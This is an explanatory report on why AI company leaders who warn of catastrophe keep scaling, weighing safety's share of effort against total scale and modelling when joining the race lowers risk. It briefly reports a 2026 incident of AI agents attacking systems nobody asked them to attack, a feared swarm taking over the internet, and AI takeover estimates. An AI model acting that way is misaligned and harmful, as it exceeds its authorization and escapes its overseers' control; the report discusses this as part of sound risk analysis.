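# AI leaders who fear catastrophe and scale to stay at the frontier: effects on safety's share of effort and on total scale

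## The question and the quantities involved

Several heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say in public that it could cause a catastrophe. They also raise the money, rent the data centers and hire the researchers to build more of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest case. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that AI beyond human ability would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he called on the industry to slow down. In November an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails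 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a "snowball of warnings" from top executives and others.

Some AI leaders think their technology might kill millions of people, yet they try to stay at the front of the field. They argue that the world is safer with careful developers there than without them. Whether or not they are right, acting on this argument affects how a company divides its people, money and machines, and outsiders can check some of those effects. A chief executive who takes the danger seriously might give safety an unusually large share of the company's effort, or might build an unusually large company and give safety an ordinary share. The central question is whether strong belief in catastrophic risk predicts a larger share of effort for safety, a larger company, or both.

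### Frontier developers and what they consume

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. As of December 2026, the main ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (through its Meta Superintelligence Labs division), and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI, which SpaceX acquired). This list is somewhat narrow. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts smaller developers with globally competitive models, such as the leading Chinese labs, and covers the five American companies first partly because Epoch AI knows the American industry better.

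Developers train a model at this level in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Both stages run on thousands of specialized chips, as do the experiments that come before them and the service that customers use afterwards. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, study and run AI models.

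Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
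|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These figures are a year old, and the companies' computing capacity is growing fast. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their machines between frontier AI and everything else.

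Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported 2025 spending on rented compute as $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

Little of a developer's compute goes into the final training run that produces a finished model. According to a figure from Anthropic relayed by a forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations each. At an H100 chip's rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, Anthropic's whole fleet of late 2025 could perform that many operations in about twelve hours. Real runs take longer, because chips run well below their rated speed and no company devotes its entire fleet to one run. Still, most of the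 machines must be doing other work, mainly running experiments and serving customers. A developer's total compute is therefore a better measure of its size than the compute used to train any one model.

### Catastrophic risk and safety work

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm so large that a society could not easily absorb or reverse it. The leaders' warnings mostly concern two forms of it, and Amodei (2026) names both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and people cannot reliably correct it or shut it down. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked machines. The other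 form is large-scale misuse, where an AI obeys a user who wants to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

A leader can believe strongly in such risks without being certain of doom. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He thinks the danger is serious but that people can reduce it. The second belief matters here because someone who expected disaster whatever anybody did would have no reason to fund a safety team.

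Safety work is research and engineering meant to prevent serious harm from AI, as distinct from making models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether criminals can misuse a model depends on the safeguards around it and how the developer tests them. He links the risk of people losing control of a model to how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Several teams share this work at Anthropic, including an interpretability team that studies how language models work internally and a "red team" that stress-tests them to find out how much they can do, according to the company's *Research* page.

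Some work is plainly safety work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes how the company's alignment team went through evaluations and internal use of Claude for actions nobody intended, and published examples. This helps people find faults but does very little to make the next model more capable. Running a hundred small experiments to find an algorithm that gets a stronger model out of the same chips is plainly capability work, whatever else the researchers may hope for.

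Much work contributes to both safety and capabilities, and the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, is the best example. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. The compute it uses could therefore be defensibly counted under either category.

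Two recent proposals classify mixed research, which improves both safety and capabilities, as capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact test, and would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss capability work labeled as something else. Both pairs of authors want a rule for slowing AI down that companies cannot game, so a strict definition suits their purpose. But a strict definition gives a lower figure for safety, and a company concerned about its reputation may prefer a looser one. If 5% of a developer's research is plainly safety and another 15% is mixed, the developer could truthfully report any safety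 share from 5% to 20%, depending on how much of the mixed work it counts.

Holding a model back also protects people, but it may never appear in a research budget. A developer could postpone a dangerous model for a year without adding any safety researchers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between progress on safety, the evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

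### Share, amount and scale

Three quantities do most of the work from here on, and public argument about AI companies often runs them together.

Total scale is all the research resources a developer commands. Safety share is safety work as a fraction of that total. Safety amount is the absolute quantity of safety work. The three fit together exactly:

safety amount = safety share × total scale

A developer with 1,000 researchers and a safety share of 10% has 100 people working on safety. If it grows to 5,000 researchers and the share drops to 4%, it has 200. Its chief executive can truthfully say that the company has doubled its safety staff, and a critic can correctly point out that safety's share of researchers has fallen by more than half.

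The total here is research effort, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and serving users, so a safety program that used 5% of the research compute would use only about 2.5% of all compute. Safety percentages from different companies are comparable only if they are shares of the same kind of total.

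Research effort can be measured in compute, staff or money, and the measures can give different results. A team that reads transcripts and designs tests, for example, uses more people and fewer chips than a team that trains large models. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic favors compute for tracking where effort goes because it is the main input to AI and among the easier inputs for an outsider to verify. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But if safety research is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas, a serious program might use little compute.

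### Four possible answers

A leader's belief in catastrophic risk could predict a larger share of effort going to safety, a greater total scale, both, or neither. For each case, the invented numbers below compare a developer whose leader is unworried with one whose leader is very worried.

| | Total scale | Safety share | Safety amount | All other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried developer | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
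| Worried developer, if belief predicts share | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |
| Worried developer, if belief predicts scale | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| Worried developer, if belief predicts both | 300 | 15% | 45 | 255 |
| Worried developer, if belief predicts neither | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |

If leaders' fear of catastrophe predicts safety's share of effort, a worried leader's company should devote a larger share of its staff and compute to safety than rivals of similar size do, and should maintain that share as it grows. This could be true even of a small company.

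If belief predicts scale, the company should resemble its rivals internally but be larger or growing faster. Its leader would tend to talk about the absolute amount of safety work, which would be impressive. The table shows why that amount is weak evidence. The worried developer has 15 units of safety work whether belief raised its share or its scale, but the larger company also does more than three times as much other research, most of it making AI more capable. In a worse case, the company grows and safety's share falls. Whether 15 units of safety work can cope with 285 units of everything else depends on the nature of AI, and these figures can't settle it.

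For fear of catastrophe to predict both a larger safety share and a larger total scale, a worried leader's company would have to outgrow its competitors while spending a smaller share of its research budget on the capabilities that customers pay for. These leaders would presumably most like to claim this outcome, but it is the hardest to achieve. It could happen if the company's carefulness attracts enough customers or talented researchers to compensate.

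Under the last answer, a leader's belief predicts neither safety's share of effort nor total scale, because something else sets both. Competition might push every developer toward the same split between safety and other work, and a rich parent company might decide how large its AI lab gets. Belief would then affect what leaders say but have little effect on what their companies do. Or it might affect things that neither quantity measures, such as whether a company delays a dangerous model or supports regulation.

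"Predict" here means that two things go together, across developers or within one developer over time, and leaves open which causes which. A leader's fear might lead to a bigger company, but a leader who runs a big company might also see more to be afraid of, or gain reasons to sound afraid. Outsiders can observe only what leaders say and do, not what they believe. The sample is also very small, with five companies, three of which belong to larger groups with other businesses. Google DeepMind would probably have a great deal of compute whatever its head thought about extinction, so its size is weak evidence about belief. Growth in scale, or the choices a leader makes when money is short, may be better evidence.

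Testing these answers starts with the leaders' own argument, since it determines what a sincere believer ought to do with a company's resources, and even a bad argument could still explain how leaders behave. Formal models and experiments on races come next, because they show what competitors tend to do when each of them fears the outcome. The arithmetic of growth follows, because safety spending can rise for years without becoming a larger share of the total. The published figures mean little without these earlier steps, so they come fourth, first for safety's share within a single company and then for belief, share and scale across all five. The leaders' conduct at the frontier comes last, because it can include restraint that doesn't appear in a research budget.

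## The argument as leaders have stated it

The leaders' reason for building a technology they fear fits into three premises and a conclusion. The frontier argument runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. Some developers are more careful than others.
3. Whoever leads the field shapes how AI turns out.
4. So the careful developers should lead.

Anthropic has stated nearly all of this argument in one sentence. In a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quoted, the company called its position "a calculated bet" that, since powerful AI may arrive regardless, the world is better off if labs that focus on safety are at the frontier. Being "at the frontier" is a weaker condition than leading it, and the difference matters a good deal to the argument.

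The argument assumes that the company making it is one of the careful ones. It also assumes that the company's presence doesn't speed up everyone else so much that the added danger outweighs the good the company does. Proponents don't always state these assumptions.

The argument also assumes that being at the frontier takes an enormous amount of compute, a premise so familiar inside the industry that leaders often leave it out. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) states it more plainly than most. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company kept seeing AI improve as it added computing power, so it sought much more compute than it had planned on. OpenAI believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. With this premise, an argument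 about who should build AI becomes an argument for a very large company, but it still doesn't specify how much of that company should work on safety.

Leaders differ on what a careful developer should do once it reaches the frontier. They have given five main answers, and OpenAI has added another that depends on AI doing the research.

### Beating a worse rival

Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis has described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. That is a reason to build AI. People who were frightened of DeepMind added a second reason, which was to build it before somebody worse did. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major cause of OpenAI's founding.

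On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange.

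Altman made most of the frontier argument in his email, but he didn't explain why Google would be worse. Musk gave a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". These fears are mostly about who would own the technology, and neither man complained that DeepMind tested its systems badly. So "careful", in this earliest version, meant something closer to "willing to share power". The plan that Altman sent in June 2015 fits that reading. OpenAI would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed AI seemed safest to him. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

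The goals of distributing AI widely and staying ahead of a rival soon came into conflict. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly agreed. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. Two months later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, was still defending the idea that many AIs of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which would mean that nobody needs to be first.

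OpenAI also set its ambitions according to its rival's budget. Altman had wanted to begin with seven to ten people, but by November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He later tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which Fortune (2024) quotes him calling the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he still thought the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. OpenAI has since written that its structure had to change to attract the capital its mission required.

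Musk has since sued OpenAI and now runs SpaceX, whose AI division competes with OpenAI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Altman could still believe that nobody can stop AI, since slowing it is a more modest goal. But an agreed slowdown assumes that companies and governments can change other people's progress, which Altman took as given in his 2015 email.

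### Pulling rivals upward

Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He gave two reasons in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. The group had concluded that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation and data, even when a model cost billions of dollars to train, and they felt that OpenAI's leadership wasn't taking the consequences seriously. OpenAI's founders had thought Google was the wrong company to build AGI, and five years later some of their senior researchers reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI.

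Anthropic's founders say that, besides winning, they hoped to start what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which competition pushes developers to copy each other's safety practices. A company publishes a safety technique and others adopt it, or it gains a reputation for responsibility and starts winning recruits and customers that its competitors want.

Amodei's best example in the interview is the responsible scaling policy, a set of rules under which a company must take stricter security and deployment measures as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and he said other companies followed within months. He also pointed to Anthropic's years of work on interpretability, which had no commercial value for most of that time and which the company published for others to use. Amodei is describing his own firm's influence. It is easy to check that rivals wrote similar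 policies soon afterwards, but harder to establish why.

Anthropic was more reluctant to lead in its early days. Amodei told the same audience that it delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it was unsure it wanted to "kick off a race". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a matching account, in which the company trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had shrunk. Anthropic also generally did not publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up the field. In September 2026 Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race.

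### Working on the models that matter

*Core views on AI safety* is the fullest statement of a different reason to be near the front, which is that useful safety research needs the most capable models. Anthropic accepted that this doesn't follow automatically from wanting to run experiments. Researchers could in principle learn what they need from small, cheap models. It gave several reasons for thinking they can't:

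- The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles.
- Researchers care about future models, so they have to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

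Anthropic argued in a footnote that researchers could not rely on other companies' models, because interpretability and retraining require much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. In its view, the research had to happen inside a company that builds such systems.

Anthropic acknowledged that this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety-minded researchers might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave them studying systems far behind the frontier. The company proposed to balance these risks but gave no rule for doing so.

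The same reasoning can make ordinary capability work look like part of the safety program. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic about what succeeding at safety would involve, has a heading about not "missing the boat on capabilities". It warns that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and lists ways to lose that access, such as failing to get enough compute or botching a major pretraining run. Everyone who prevents those failures helps safety in a sense, but if that made their work safety research, nearly everyone at the company would be a safety researcher.

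### Having a voice in policy

A frontier developer may also get a better hearing from governments. Altman's email to Musk of June 24, 2015 contains an early hint of this idea. The two had been planning a letter about AI regulation, and Altman proposed waiting to release it until the new lab was under way, with a message along the lines of "now that we are doing this". He suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* records that the email became public through the case *Musk v. Altman*.

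Eleven years later, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) shows that a leading company can bring evidence, practical experience and money to such a debate. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks and now matter strategically to nations. He also learned from Anthropic's attempts to write rules for itself that a rigid list can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort with requirements that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for its proposals.

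He has come to favor much stricter regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic settled on transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 he wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

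Academics and campaigners influence AI policy without building frontier models, and Amodei does not claim that a company must build them to be heard. A company that sells AI also has an interest in how governments regulate it. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit the companies it covers.

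### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

Amodei makes his most forceful claims about countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagines powerful AI as a nation of 100 million geniuses in a data center, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on drone manufacturing, and so on. He says a country without such AI, or even three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, because automated police and surveillance don't depend on people who might refuse orders. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

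Anthropic applies the frontier argument to countries in a 2026 paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, with democracies in the role of the careful developers. It argues that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

The argument also fits awkwardly with the leaders' warnings. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. One of those remedies, as Semafor summarized it, is for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. That goal is reasonable, but it gives a company no way to choose between speed and care when they conflict.

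Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei doesn't specify which capabilities matter, how large a lead must be, or how long it must last. Bauschard also asks why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, he adds, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

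### Building a machine to do the safety research

OpenAI has a newer reason to stay at the frontier. It wants to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could run research on its own under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has already built an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days. OpenAI hopes the full researcher could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, as well as on making AI more capable.

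Pachocki says that pursuing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, is the only way to remain at the frontier, which is the same reason he gave for buying compute in 2017. He thinks the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is defense. In his view, somebody will misuse powerful AI or lose control of it, and the world will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure its infrastructure and stop intruders.

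Yet both statements give many reasons for delay. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. Pachocki calls racing ahead at all costs absurd, and believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement for similar reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI seemed to believe that it must pursue this research to stay relevant and that the field as a whole should probably do it more slowly. A company can sincerely believe both, and if it does, it will keep building until someone arranges the slowdown.

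### Amodei's restatement of November 2026

Amodei reached a similar view for different reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, he explained why he now favored slowing down. He had thought little of the idea in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the 2026 models, researchers have plenty to study. He also thought that recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up the whole field, and that the swarm attack earlier in the year showed where this could lead. He thought an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger.

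*Core views on AI safety* treated the pace of AI as something to prepare for. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a slower transition but had to plan for the one it expected. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and governments together arrange pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The change matters for the frontier argument because his proposal treats the pace as something they can influence.

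*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, is Amodei's most careful account of why Anthropic exists. He starts by arguing that the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like a roll of the dice. He wants others to judge Anthropic by whether its existence leaves the total risk from AI lower than it would otherwise have been. This standard is stricter than being more careful than one's rivals, because even the most careful company in the industry could fail it by making all the others hurry.

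Amodei writes that in the race to the top, Anthropic is meant to show by example that a company can behave responsibly, and to use market pressure to get other companies to do the same. He rejects the common assumption that the race is to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe version. He gives hiring as an example of the market pressure. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

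He admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top, because a leading company can pull others upward more strongly but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he says the strategy also works for companies that aren't leading, though less powerfully, contrary to what he calls a common assumption. He doesn't say how much less powerfully, or how much being ahead adds to the pace, and a company choosing between first place and third would need at least a rough idea of both. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, though he concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

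In the rest of the restatement, he writes that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever lost that belief, he writes, it would stop. Short of a halt, he wants to slow down, and he outlines legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

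In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, reads these passages as an admission. He describes Anthropic as running two races at once, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both. He doubts that the first race justifies the second, since a company can race to the top from second place or a tie for first. His doubt is stronger because he considers Anthropic's "top" still badly inadequate. Someone who thought Anthropic's practices were nearly sufficient could accept the rest of his reading and still think the first race justifies the second.

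### What position each version needs, and what it implies for safety's share

The versions call for quite different positions in the field, and none of the leaders' statements attaches a number to safety's share of effort.

| Version | Statement | Position it needs | What the leader says about safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a worse rival | Altman to Musk, 2015 | First place, or at least ahead of that rival | Safety is a "first-class requirement"; no figure |
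| Race to the top | Amodei, September 2026 | Close enough to compete; first place helps | A "substantial fraction" of efforts; no figure |
| Research on frontier models | Anthropic, 2023 | Close to the frontier | Allocation will change with the evidence; no figure |
| Voice in policy | Amodei, June 2026 | Neither, though closeness helps | Nothing |
| Keeping authoritarian states behind | Amodei, June 2026 | First place for a group of democracies; neither for any one company | Nothing |
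| Automated alignment research | OpenAI, September 2026 | Close to the frontier | Safety work is "at the center" of the effort; no figure |

Only Altman's 2015 reasoning depends on a particular company winning. If the danger is that Google develops advanced AI first, a careful developer that finishes second has failed to prevent it. The other arguments support being first less strongly than the rhetoric about racing suggests. A safety researcher can learn a great deal from a model slightly behind the best one, and a company that loses the lead can still take recruits from its rivals as long as good researchers still want to work there.

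Democracies could stay ahead of China even if Anthropic dropped from first to fourth among American developers. Amodei's preferred tools for preserving that lead, such as controls on chip exports, don't require Anthropic to grow. So the argument about authoritarian states justifies somebody in a democracy building frontier AI, but gives a sixth or seventh American company little reason to join.

Staying close to the frontier is expensive even for a company that wants to be third rather than first, because Pachocki's point about compute still applies and the leading models keep improving. Most versions of the argument therefore favor a large total scale and give leaders who sincerely believe them good reason to raise a lot of money.

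The two arguments have different implications for safety's share of effort. A company trying to beat a worse rival has a reason to limit any safety work that might make it lose the lead, since losing would defeat the purpose. A company running a race to the top should want to give safety a large share and publish the figure, because rivals can't copy a figure they never see. Amodei's "substantial fraction" is a weak start on publishing one, because it covers informing the public about risks as well as research, and readers can't tell what it is a fraction of.

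Taken literally, the argument that safety research requires frontier models implies the largest share for safety. A company that does capability work only to have such models to study should do no more of it than that requires, and put the rest of its effort into safety. The hope of automating alignment research allows a small share today and a very large one once AI systems can do the research. By mid-August 2026, AI agents were already doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. A company could redirect such labor to safety far more quickly than it could retrain its staff, so safety's share would depend largely on whether the company chose to do so.

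*Core views on AI safety* comes closest to a rule for how beliefs about risk should affect a company's use of resources. Anthropic described three kinds of world, in which safety is fairly easy, takes a major scientific effort, or is essentially impossible. In the worst case, its job would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. Close to the worst case, it might turn everyone's efforts toward safety research and a halt to AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic expected its allocation of resources to "rapidly adjust" as it learned which world it was in. Under that plan, leaders who became more frightened would move their companies' effort toward safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the previous few months had convinced him the risks required more prudence than before.

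## Testing whether the argument holds

A careful developer that joins the competition at the frontier may lower the risk of catastrophe by leading in place of somebody more reckless. It may also raise the risk, because another well-funded competitor may make everyone move faster. Amodei admits that both effects exist but doesn't say how big either is, so testing the argument means working out how big each would have to be for it to hold.

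### A break-even test

Let P be the risk of catastrophe if a less careful rival leads, and e the fraction of that risk a careful leader would remove. Let q be the chance that joining the race puts the careful developer in the lead. Finally, let a be the acceleration cost, the added risk that arises when a careful developer's presence makes the whole field move faster. The comparison takes three lines:

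1. Risk if the careful developer stays out: P
2. Risk if it joins: q × P × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × P + a, which simplifies to P − q × P × e + a
3. Joining lowers the risk only if q × P × e > a

The numbers in these two illustrations are invented.

| | P | e | q | Gain before the acceleration cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: a serious risk that care can reduce | 25% | 40% | 30% | 3 percentage points |
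| Illustration: a nearly insoluble problem | 95% | 2% | 30% | about 0.6 percentage points |

In the 25% case, a company that adds 2 points of risk by speeding up the field still does some good, because the total risk falls from 25% to 24%. If it adds 4 points, the total rises to 26% and the world would have been safer without the company, however careful it is. In the 95% case, adding a single point by speeding up the field is enough for the company to do more harm than good.

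Speed adds risk because safety work takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI development going twice as fast. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaced it, and would know less about safety by the time AI reached any given level of capability. Legislatures also can't work twice as fast to keep up.

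If two extra years of preparation would cut the risk in the 25% case to 15%, each month is worth about 0.4 points. A company that brought dangerous AI forward by more than about seven months would then cancel its own 3-point gain. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anyone who agrees with him must also think that losing months of preparation does serious harm, so a stronger case for pacing makes joining the race harder to justify.

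The formula includes only the benefit of leading, while Anthropic also hopes to improve its rivals through the race to the top. Suppose a careful developer that fails to lead still gets the leader to remove a fraction s of the risk. Joining then reduces the risk by a further (1 − q) × P × s. In the 25% case, an s of 10% would add 1.75 points, more than half the benefit from leading. A company with no chance of leading could match the original 3 points by making its rivals 12% safer. This is probably the best hope for a company in third or fourth place, though it depends on rivals changing their behavior.

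The formula also assumes that a less careful company would otherwise lead. If an equally careful one would have led anyway, a newcomer gains nothing by taking its place and still speeds up the field.

### Why more fear can weaken the case

If e stayed fixed, more fear would always strengthen the case for joining, since doubling P would double the gain. But the reasons to think the risk is very high are often also reasons to think care won't help much. Someone who puts P at 95% usually believes that nobody, including a careful company, knows how to control an AI far more capable than people.

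If we crudely assume that e is always 100% minus P, care helps less as disaster becomes more likely. With q at 30%, the gain is 2.7 points when P is 10%, peaks at 7.5 points when P is 50%, and drops to 1.4 points when P is 95%. The true relationship is unknown, but if care stops helping as disaster becomes certain, the case for joining will be strongest when P is somewhere in the middle.

People who think the problem is nearly insoluble therefore have reason to refuse to build. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since Amodei says the company would stop building if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because no other belief would justify the race to the top.

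If catastrophe is already 95% likely once somebody builds the technology, speeding up can't add much to that probability. But joining might also make governments less likely to stop everyone from building it. If a halt would remove nearly all the danger, reducing the chance of one by a single percentage point adds about 0.95 points of risk, which is more than the 0.6-point reduction the careful developer hoped for.

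Some researchers think the risk of catastrophe is high but can be reduced. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the most favorable plan, which involves international cooperation, and at 75% when there is almost no dedicated effort to prevent it. Going from 75% to 7% would remove about nine-tenths of the risk, but no company can arrange international cooperation alone.

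A rough plan for a responsible company that has to manage without it appears in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. The company leads by one to twelve months and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk. Even so, takeover by a misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". A careful leader could still make a difference. If such a leader cut the risk from 75% to 50%, e would be a third, and a 30% chance of leading would lower the expected risk by 7.5 percentage points. The case for joining depends on the difference between what a careless leader and a careful one would do, and a person can be very frightened and still think that difference is large.

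### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

People who say that AI is coming anyway may mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it just as soon even if one company drops out. The difference matters a lot here because a company that dropped out might delay AI by a year without preventing it, and that delay could reduce the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points.

The most direct defense of the premise comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so he rejects the idea that they all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He says these companies would be delighted if Anthropic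 left, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. If everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stopped working on its capabilities, he expects that progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off on balance.

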